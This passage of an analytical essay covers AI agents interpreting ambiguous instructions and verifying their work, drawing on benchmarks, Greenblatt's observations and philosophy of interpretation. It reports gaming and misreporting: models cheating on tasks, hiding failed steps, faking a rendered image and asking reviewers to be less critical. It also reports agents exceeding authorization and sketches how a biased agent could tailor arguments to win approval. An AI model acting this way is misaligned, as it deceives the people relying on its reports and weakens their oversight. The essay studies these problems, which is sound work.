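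In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs it was studying could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra had little obvious reason to prefer this conclusion, so it may well have been an honest mistake. But the report looked like ordinary research, and it would have misled a reader who didn't have the raw data.

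In November, Epoch graded six newer models by hand and found that none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects from its staff.

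A principal can be misled even when it receives the actual work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, one of which called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture rendered from it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, while its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed these defects.

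A summary of a large volume of work can hide what individual agents did. One case study in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about research at Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which many agents worked to improve a single score. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge first reported that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. A closer look at individual agents showed that one had killed its own run to copy a competitor.

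Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026, mostly from experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt found that overselling and cheating were concentrated in tasks that were large, very difficult or hard to check with a program. On some types of task that combined these features, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

Several of the examples concern what the agent left out of its report. One model, asked to set up some computers, ran a script that printed errors, then reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found the failure only when trying to use the machines. In another case, several agents worked separately to raise a score, and a different model combined their approaches. Its summary did not flag that one approach was cheating, although a close reader could have worked this out from the details. When Greenblatt asked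 about cheating, the model identified it immediately.

When Greenblatt directly asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered that it had not. A principal who depends on an agent's account can therefore get a more accurate one by asking specific questions, at least with these models. Knowing what to ask is difficult, especially when the work requires expertise the principal lacks.

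Greenblatt suspects that training caused the problem, because graders rewarded work that looked successful on tasks where they couldn't easily check whether it had succeeded. This is the incentive condition applied to training. But the models' behaviour seemed to come more from learned habits and motivated reasoning than from a deliberate plan, and Greenblatt often couldn't distinguish misalignment from a lack of ability.

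Anthropic's own assessments are more favourable. Its system cards presented Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as well aligned, and it called a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned release by a significant margin. Greenblatt attributes part of the difference to unusual use, since many of the tasks ran for a long time unsupervised and pushed the models to their limits. Some people also told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less, though it was less competent on loosely specified tasks. One researcher's experience can't show how common the problem is, and the system cards may not either if they mostly cover work that is easier to check.

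Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would greatly diminish within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty, but thought it very likely to persist where even experts disagree about quality. Seven months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In a separate review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. Many users disliked the model, but some who worked on hard problems in mathematics, where users can most easily tell whether it succeeded, were enthusiastic.

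### Results that are easier to check than to produce

Some results take far less effort to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. For work like this, an agent can be much more capable than its principal without being any better able to mislead them about the result.

Computer-checked proofs extend this to very difficult problems. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small program verifies every step. In *AI #196*, thezvi reported that after Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A computer can check all 17.4 million lines, which nobody could read carefully. A mathematician then needs to examine only the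 statement and the definitions it relies on. A false step is no more likely to pass because the proof is long or its author is skilled.

People can also redesign a task to make its result easier to check. One formula can take many equivalent forms, which an AI judge might fail to recognise, so Chandra and colleagues gave the agents specific values to put into their formulas and compared the resulting numbers. For the customer records, the manager could ask for a list of the accounts the agent plans to delete, grouped by reason. The company could also keep deleted accounts recoverable for a year, so that late effects appear while it can still reverse the decision.

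Random checks are more likely to catch an agent that often departs from the intended reading. If the company has a 10% chance of checking each departure and a 60% chance of accepting one it checks, the agent has only a 4% chance of getting caught each time. Over 100 independent departures, though, the company has a 98% chance of catching at least one. If one rejection leads the company to review everything the agent has done, rare checks can deter an agent that would depart often, but they do much less against an agent that departs once, in a case that matters.

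A seemingly obvious remedy, delaying the agent's reward until late effects appear, could backfire. Greenblatt warns that capable models might also learn to make their results look good over the longer period, even by tampering with the evidence that determines their reward.

Capable models can also help with checking. Astra's answers helped physicists find errors in their own solutions, and Greenblatt found that a separate AI reviewer usually gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. The reviewers did better when Greenblatt named the kind of cheating to look for, and worse when the agent under review chose their instructions, because the agent sometimes asked for a less critical review. A principal who uses an AI reviewer should therefore write the reviewer's instructions without the agent's help.

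Reviewers did not solve the problem on the hardest tasks. Greenblatt combined reviewers with prompts tailored to particular failures, and estimated that this fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to become less reliable when similar reviews had already guided the agents' work. An agent that revises its work until a reviewer approves may end up with work that merely suits that reviewer.

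### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the principal wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program with a proof that it works. The agent writes the requirement as "each item in the output is no larger than the next" and proves that its program meets it. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement. The programmer needed the output to contain the same items as the input too, but didn't mention it because it seemed obvious.

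Choosing a formal statement is therefore an act of interpretation, and an agent that writes both the statement and the proof still has latitude in that choice. Formalising the task makes the choice easier to inspect, since a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, but the principal, or someone the principal trusts, has to be able to read the statement. The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because mathematicians already agree on what it means. New business software rarely comes with such an agreed statement.

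Tests of ordinary code have the same limit. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to an asynchronous design, which lets it switch between tasks while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they ran the old code. The model described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility, which was accurate but obscured that the conversion hadn't happened.

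The manager could also write a test for the customer records, checking that no record past its retention date remains in the database. An agent could pass this test by deleting every record the company has. A second test, checking that no other record is missing, would rule this out and protect inactive accounts still within their retention dates. But both tests would still pass if the agent deleted expired records that the manager wanted to archive for the auditors.

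## How better knowledge of the principal narrows the readings

The manager would not need more tests if the agent understood that the auditors wanted to see the expired records. According to the counterargument, a more capable agent is more likely to understand this because it notices more in the company's files and draws better conclusions from them. It can also tell when the files leave the answer unclear, and ask.

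### Updating on two pieces of evidence

Bayes' rule shows how evidence narrows the readings. Let P(*r*) be the probability the agent gives to reading *r* at first, and let P(*E* | *r*) be how likely the evidence *E* would be if the manager meant *r*. After seeing the evidence, the agent should give the reading the probability

P(*r* | *E*) = P(*r*) × P(*E* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′*) × P(*E* | *r′*)

where the sum runs over every reading the agent has thought of.

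Suppose the agent starts with only the instruction to clear out the old customer records. It then finds an email from the auditors telling the manager that they will need those records, and a log showing that the manager archived the old records before last year's audit.

| Reading | At first | Chance of the email | Chance of the log entry | After the email | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
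| Delete records past their retention date | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Move old records to an archive | 30% | 80% | 80% | 64.9% | 88.5% |
| Remove duplicates | 20% | 40% | 20% | 21.6% | 7.4% |
| Delete all inactive accounts | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

For the archive reading, the first step multiplies 0.30 by 0.80 to get 0.24. The same products for all four readings add up to 0.37, so the archive reading's new probability is 0.24 / 0.37, or 64.9%. The second step repeats this with the new probabilities, assuming that the email and the log entry are independent once we know what the manager meant.

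Entropy, used earlier to measure disagreement between interpreters, can also measure one agent's uncertainty. Here it falls from 1.85 bits to 1.37 after the email, then to 0.64 after the log entry. By the earlier 5% threshold, the number of plausible readings falls from four to two, and deleting the inactive accounts is no longer one of them.

A weaker agent with access to the same files might learn less from them. If it skips the email and the log, its best guess is still to delete the expired records. If it reads the email but doesn't realise that last year's archive is relevant to this year's instruction, it stops at 65%.

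Evidence can also make a good agent less certain. The stronger agent in the first example gave deleting the expired records a 94% probability. With the same chances as in the table, the auditors' email would lower that to 72% and raise the agent's entropy from 0.40 bits to 1.05. The log entry would then put archiving ahead of deletion, at 57% to 42%. Correct updating reduces an agent's uncertainty on average, but a single discovery may show that the agent was too confident.

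Whether the remaining doubt justifies a question depends on what a mistake would cost. The agent should ask when

chance of being wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

Suppose asking a question delays the manager by two hours and a mistake takes ten hours to repair. If the agent's reading is 65% likely to be right, the expected repair time from acting on it is 3.5 hours, so the agent should ask. At 88.5% it is about 1.2 hours, so the agent should go ahead. But if a mistake would take a hundred hours to repair, the agent should ask even at 88.5%. An agent that knows its principal well would interrupt less often, and mostly over decisions that are hard to reverse.

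The calculation depends on the agent estimating the chances sensibly and listing the right reading. If the manager wanted printed copies for the auditors and the agent never thought of this, evidence about the other four readings would not lead it there. Finding more readings therefore helps an honest agent, although it also gives a biased one more to choose from.

### How well models infer what people mean

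Recent models are good at filling in what a speaker leaves out, at least in simple settings. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested this with a building task in which some instructions omitted details. One simulated speaker, Pragmatic Pia, expected the listener to fill in the gaps from context. Without examples or advice, OpenAI's GPT model did what Pia meant 98% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 92.4% and Google's Gemini 88.8%. The models' reported confidence was also lower when an instruction left something out, a signal an agent needs in order to know when to ask.

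The models did worse with a second speaker, Literal Lisa, for whom the natural guess was often wrong. They still tended to choose what most speakers would mean, although their choices became less consistent. An agent faces a similar problem with the manager who uses "clear out" to mean "archive", because it has to learn how the manager differs from other people.

Performance also drops when an instruction omits more. *SynthDCB* (2026) tested nine models on controlling devices, with the same tasks worded in eight styles. Informal wording lowered performance only moderately when it kept the concrete requirements. When the instructions left more details implicit, the success rate of OpenAI's Astra fell by 36.3 percentage points, a relative drop of almost 45%. Its accuracy on individual device settings fell by only 22.8 points, so it still got parts of many tasks right. Some of the missing details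 may have been impossible for any model to infer.

Inferring a goal that someone has never stated is harder still. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether four families of open models could identify a person's true goals, including hidden ones, from that person's plan. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every goal and no others, and the models had mixed success.

### Predicting a particular person

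Studies that use models to predict survey answers test knowledge of individuals more directly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes how earlier researchers built an AI agent for each of 1,052 Americans and asked it questions from a national survey that the person had also answered. They compared the agents' accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers. Agents based on interviews came close to that standard, while agents given only demographic facts did worse.

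People contradict themselves, so a model's accuracy should be measured against how consistently they repeat their own answers. If someone gives the same answer on a second occasion only 80% of the time, we can't expect a model to match their answers much more often than that. A model that matched 72% of their answers would be 90% as accurate as the person's own repeat answers.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a pooled reliability of 0.78 for people's scores when they take the same questionnaire twice, where 1 would be perfect. In the standard theory of test scores, the highest possible correlation between a person's stable attitude and their score on one occasion is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.88 here. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than real people, with a reliability of 0.93 when it answered repeatedly as the same simulated respondents, but this doesn't make its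 answers accurate for any particular person.

An agent can learn only so much from a person's past. If the manager uses "clear out" differently from one month to the next, last year's emails can't fully settle what it means today. The agent needs evidence from today, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the manager, unless the manager has no definite intention.

A model can also score well by knowing how people answer in general. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared models' predictions with people's answers to 133 questions. The average prediction for each question correlated well (0.77) with the average answer. But after the researchers subtracted each question's average, the predictions explained only 4.4% of the remaining variation between individuals. Swapping the predictions among participants cut that share to 0.04% at most, so the models had learned a little about each person.

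The two results are compatible, because a model that always gives the most common answer will match many people's answers. Interviews may also give a model more information than the personal profiles in the second study did. *Probable but Not Valid* also mentions a model trained on survey data that predicted people's missing answers well but did worse on questions that had never been in the survey. An agent with years of the manager's emails could face the same problem if this is the company's first audit.

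### From doubt to a question

In a survey, where the questions are already listed, a model can easily defer to the person when it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a "digital twin" that filled in a participant's answer when the model gave that answer a probability above 75%, and otherwise left the question to the participant. An agent at work has no such list, so it has to notice that it is making a choice before it can ask about it.

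People also find it hard to notice gaps. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested whether models could find the gaps that would stop someone from implementing a research idea as described. Two machine learning researchers tried the same tasks. They scored 52 and 65 out of 100 on two measures of identifying the unresolved decision, but 90 and 97 on writing a useful request for clarification once they knew what the decision was.

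*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents ask when they are in doubt during routine software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. It used 69 tasks based on documented incidents and features of real tools, with 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. Within each task, the files and the correct action stayed the same. The agents could act without approval.

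Across five combinations of model and software, agents touched the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Of the runs in which agents acted, 68% were correct and stayed within bounds when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 9% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects.

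The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. But when the intended action became vaguer, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code asked in 30% of runs at the clearest level, 63% at the third and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent a concrete question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while a vague purpose leaves it with nothing specific to ask. The request "Clear out the old customer records" is vague about both the target and the action.

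The overall rate of asking ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Haiku in Claude Code. It also depended on the *harness*, the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its actions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after writing a plan. A model may therefore have enough doubt to stop, but still not ask the principal a question that would resolve it.

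### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent is even less likely to ask about a restriction that it doesn't know exists. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated gaps in a task's goal, its context (such as which data source to use) and its constraints (such as which files the agent may open). They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, then versions that made each kind of information ambiguous or removed it. In a scheduling task, for example, one version made a ban on using private material ambiguous and another left it out. Five models in four harnesses produced 20,160 runs.

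Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs. To estimate the value of an answer, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

| Information given | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
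| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, the agents usually failed to finish, and answers to their questions would have roughly tripled their success rate. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a constraint. Answers would have helped little in these cases because the agents rarely asked questions. A principal who checked only whether the work was done would think these runs had succeeded.

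The zero in the last row is partly due to the test's design, which held agents to rules nobody had told them. An employee might guess some of these rules, such as not opening someone else's credentials, but not all of them. The result still shows a weakness in the counterargument. An agent assigns probabilities only to the questions it has considered, so it can be certain about what the manager wants and still miss a restriction the manager took for granted.

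*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with a principal the agent can reach. In one of its illustrations, someone asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The agent could consult a simulated principal, who answered questions and refused proposals that went too far, but never volunteered what the limits were.

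Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, did something their principal had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They consulted the principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may have prevented some overstepping, but agents may also ask more when they are already being careful, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the answers.

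The harm a mistake could do should affect whether an agent asks, but agents in these studies paid little attention to it. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when an error would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared system. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of tasks in which overstepping did or did not cause direct harm, and found no reliable overall difference. An agent that estimates its uncertainty correctly but ignores the potential harm will ask too often about duplicate records and too rarely about deleting accounts.

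### Whether stronger models did better

Agents that were better at tasks were not reliably better at handling doubt. When Huang and colleagues tested five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions. With incomplete instructions, they came fourth and fifth, with average success rates of 17.0% and 13.6%, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash came first with 24.8%. The ranking stayed the same in an estimate that supplied answers to the models' questions, which suggests that the OpenAI models didn't do worse just because they asked more questions and left tasks unfinished.

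*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a failing tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask. A model passed a pair only if it got both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing would score zero.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action but held back on only 65.4% of those that didn't. Opus was the only model that was better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Across all 17 models, solving the first task of a pair made a model very slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the second. Changes between generations of models were mixed.

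More reasoning didn't help overall either. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. How often a model and harness completed tasks was also uncorrelated with how often they overstepped.

These results count against the idea that asking at the right time comes automatically with general ability. They are weaker evidence against the claim that knowing the principal better narrows the readings, because the benchmarks compare models on tasks with deliberate gaps, and most give the agent little information about the person it works for. Ji and colleagues point out that a real workplace has context that helps people identify the right target. A strong agent with the auditors' email and last year's log could do well on the customer records and still do badly when nothing in its files shows which branch is "the old one".

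The tests also have only one correct action per task, so an agent could lose points for a different action that a reasonable principal would accept. But this can't explain every failure. Liu and colleagues found that in tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had shown the agent that reason. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content anyway.

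### Knowing and acting

There is an older dispute about whether a system that understands a wish will also serve it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. A human rescuer would not need to be told to avoid either outcome. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it shares all the user's standards of judgement.

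The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so some readers took the essay as a prediction that AI would struggle to understand people. Yudkowsky rejected this interpretation in a May 2024 note. The essay was about how complex human values are, and therefore how much a developer would have to get a superintelligence to *want*, not what it could predict.

Rob Bensinger made the distinction in the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". On this view, the programmers' imperfect understanding shapes the system's initial goals, and the system keeps pursuing those goals even once it is intelligent enough to understand what the programmers really wanted. If the agent's goal is to free storage, learning that the manager wants an archive gives it no reason to create one.

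Matthew Barnett replied in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 not only understood what people intended by their instructions but generally carried it out, and that it could say which outcomes were good or bad about as well as an ordinary person. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Bensinger, both associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, never thought that AI would fail to understand human values. But he argued that people at the institute had expected it to be difficult both to specify what humans want and to get a system to pursue it, and that GPT-4 was evidence that specifying it was easier than they had thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

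A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, gives a reason why understanding and compliance might develop together. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have to grasp concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early. The essay acknowledges that a system can know a concept without acting on it. But if a model already understands "do what the manager meant", developers can train it to do that, whereas the user of the Outcome Pump had to describe the goal in terms of distance.

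Both sides expect more capable models to understand instructions better. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically on tasks like filling a cauldron, as the enchanted broom does in *Fantasia* when it keeps fetching water until the room floods. If compliance keeps pace with understanding, more capable agents should also depart from their principals' intentions less often, even when they have new ways to do so.

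Yudkowsky and Bensinger's view implies that a system's compliance depends on its goals, however well it understands the principal. If those goals differ even slightly from the principal's, the difference may not show until the system is capable enough to find a better way to achieve its own, as with the agent that valued storage. Both sides would therefore expect current models to behave well, so this good behaviour is weaker evidence about much more capable models.

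To tell the predictions apart, researchers need to measure what a model knows about an intention separately from what it does. Choi and colleagues did this and found that some models recognised the intent and still took the loophole, but they had given those models a competing goal. The agents that carried on after seeing a reason to stop had no such goal in their instructions. They may have overlooked the information, or training may have given them a strong habit of finishing tasks. Better understanding would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

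### A model of the principal has two uses

What an agent knows about its principal can also help it predict which justifications the principal will accept. The manager's emails might show that she wants the records archived, but also that she approves almost anything described as a cost saving and rarely opens attachments on a Friday.

Suppose that archiving the records would free 150 GB and the manager is certain to approve it. Deleting the inactive accounts would free 900 GB, but a generic argument for it has only a 15% chance of approval. If a rejected proposal frees nothing and has no other downside, proposing deletion frees an expected 135 GB, so an agent that values only storage proposes archiving. If the emails let it write an argument with a 40% chance of approval, the expected saving from deletion rises to 360 GB and it proposes that instead. An honest agent that read the same emails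 would become more confident in archiving.

Knowing the reviewer's beliefs also helps a biased agent judge how far it can push an argument before reaching the limit in the theory of persuasion described earlier. If models mostly know what people in general think, as the survey research suggests, they will judge that limit less precisely, but also be less precise about what an unusual manager means.

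An honest agent has reason to ask "do you want these archived or deleted?" because the answer removes doubt, but a biased agent does better not to ask, because a clear answer rules out a reading it might otherwise have defended. If a capable agent asks few questions, a company can't tell from that alone whether the agent already understands the manager or prefers not to hear the answer.

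## Whether a perfect interpreter would still have a choice

Even for an agent that knew everything about its principal, an instruction might have more than one reading. The manager in the customer records example may never have decided whether some of the records were "old", and then no evidence could show what she meant for those records. This limits the counterargument, because understanding the manager better can narrow the readings only where she had a definite meaning in mind.

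### Missing evidence and missing facts

*Underdetermination* means that the evidence so far does not settle which reading the principal meant, though more evidence could. *Indeterminacy* means that no evidence could settle it, because there is no fact about which reading the principal meant.

Suppose the manager's company once bought a rival and imported its customer records. Each imported record has two dates, one for when the customer joined the rival and one for when the record was imported. If the manager always goes by the import date, an agent that doesn't know this faces underdetermination, and one question would resolve it. But she may never have noticed that there are two dates, and her answer might depend on which one she saw first. Even if the agent knew exactly how she would respond to every version of the question, there might still be no fact about which date she meant.

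The Bayesian calculation for the customer records covered only underdetermination, because it assumed that the manager meant exactly one of the four readings. The disagreement among interpreters that He and colleagues measured could come from either source.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that language is full of indeterminacy. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his best-known example. A linguist meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests this translation by asking "gavagai?" in front of various animals and noting when the speaker agrees.

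A second linguist writes down "undetached rabbit part" instead. Wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts, so the speaker's answers fit this translation equally well. The first linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to show that the word means a whole rabbit. But the second linguist can translate the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" as "is part of the same rabbit as", which makes the "yes" consistent with "undetached rabbit part" too.

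Quine's broader argument started from science, where different theories can fit all possible observations. He thought once we adopt a theory, it settles the facts about the world. But two translators who accept the same theory of the world can still attribute different theories to the speaker. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation correct, because he believed the physical facts settle every other fact.

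Noam Chomsky objected that this was just the underdetermination that every science faces. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the choice that remains even after we have settled on a theory of the world. Other critics find the conclusion hard to believe because it implies that even our own words have no definite meaning for us.

Whoever is right, much of this indeterminacy makes no difference to an AI agent. If one agent takes "record" to mean a whole record and another takes it to mean all of a record's undetached parts, both delete the same rows, so the two readings add no latitude. Quine also thought that translations could diverge least for sentences closely tied to what people can observe. An instruction to delete a named file is closely tied to observation, so it leaves less room for interpretation than an instruction to treat customers fairly.

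### Davidson's principle of charity

Quine's student Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, because what the speaker says depends on both. If a speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, we can conclude that the words mean "it is raining" only if we assume that the speaker usually notices the rain. Davidson's *principle of charity* supplies such assumptions. An interpreter following it makes the speaker's behaviour as intelligible as possible by treating the speaker as a rational person whose beliefs mostly make sense.

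Charity still leaves some choices open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who calls emeralds "blue". We could say that she uses "blue" to mean green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought nothing in the world settles which interpretation is correct, as long as the interpreter adjusts everything else to match. He considered this harmless and compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Temperature is real even though the two scales give different numbers for the same air.

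The same choice can matter for an instruction. Suppose the manager asks the agent to delete old accounts and gives as an example an account last used by its owner eight months ago. The account should go if "old" means unused for six months, but stay if it means unused for a year and she has misremembered the date. The agent could tell her the correct date and see whether she changes her mind, so this is probably underdetermination. For it to be Davidson's indeterminacy, no such test could distinguish the two interpretations. The agent would then predict the same reaction from her to finding the account missing under either interpretation, and could use that prediction as its guide.

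### Lewis's constraints

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked what makes an interpretation correct, instead of how anyone could discover it. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the laws and causal connections that govern him. Lewis then asked how far these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and proposed six constraints on the answer:

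- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and training.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he and the people he talks to generally try to speak truthfully, and expect this of each other.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
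- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or ours.

Lewis accepted that the meanings of parts of sentences could be indeterminate, as in Quine's examples. He also accepted an "indeterminacy of compromise", which arises when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly and several strike an equally good balance. One of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations that assign different beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, Lewis would conclude that we had not found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

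The indeterminacy of compromise is the kind most likely to affect an ordinary instruction. The manager may want both the lowest possible storage bill and never to lose a customer's data, without having noticed that these conflict. Some of her behaviour fits the interpretation that she cares most about the bill, and some fits the interpretation that she cares most about the data.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) considered what to do if the best interpretations of a person tie and conflict. We can credit Karl only with the attitudes that all of them assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. An agent that took the cautious option would delete only the records that its manager wants deleted according to all the best interpretations. An agent that took the daring option would conclude that its manager wants some records both deleted and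 kept, which wouldn't help it decide what to do with them.

### Dennett's patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett expected more troublesome indeterminacy than Davidson or Lewis did. He considered beliefs to be patterns in behaviour, and illustrated what makes a pattern real with pictures of black bars made from 900 dots, with random errors. We could describe such a picture by listing every dot, or by saying "evenly spaced bars" and listing the exceptions. If the second description is shorter, the pattern is real despite the errors.

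People's behaviour doesn't fit any simple description perfectly, so two interpreters may find different patterns in it and dismiss different actions as noise. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and each sometimes predicts her behaviour wrongly. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can count his wrong prediction as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. If both are equally reliable in the long run, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the description of her real beliefs.

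Dennett therefore rejected the comparison with temperature scales. Switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live. Similarly, two agents with equally good models of the manager might make different decisions about her records without either having misunderstood her.

Dennett accepted that someone with enough physical detail could have predicted what Ella would do. But in relying on that detail, they would no longer be interpreting her in terms of beliefs and desires. An agent could in theory predict the manager's every word this way and still not know which interpretation to act on, because no further fact would settle which one was right.

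### Telling wants from mistakes

Davidson and Lewis both assume that people are roughly rational, and a mathematical result shows how much depends on such an assumption. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered a machine that knows a person's *policy* π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The machine tries to split π into a *reward function* *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π.

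Every pair that fits has an opposite that fits equally well. Let −*p* be the planner that does for any reward what *p* would do for its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π

The manager's decision to archive the records therefore has at least two explanations.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the customers' data | Picks the option that serves her aim best | Archives the records |
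| To lose the customers' data | Picks the option that serves her aim worst | Archives the records |

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because both lines predict the same actions in every situation. Any set of wants can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. This would make it very risky for an agent to act on what it thinks she wants. Whatever the agent does, there is a possible set of wants for which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

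Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated, even though it seems absurd. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the opposite pair is about as simple.

Other useless explanations are even simpler. One is that the manager wants nothing and just follows her policy, and another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. The program for either needs little more than the policy, which any explanation has to reproduce. A realistic explanation would also have to describe her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for wine or chocolate. It is therefore probably more complex, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.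 Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

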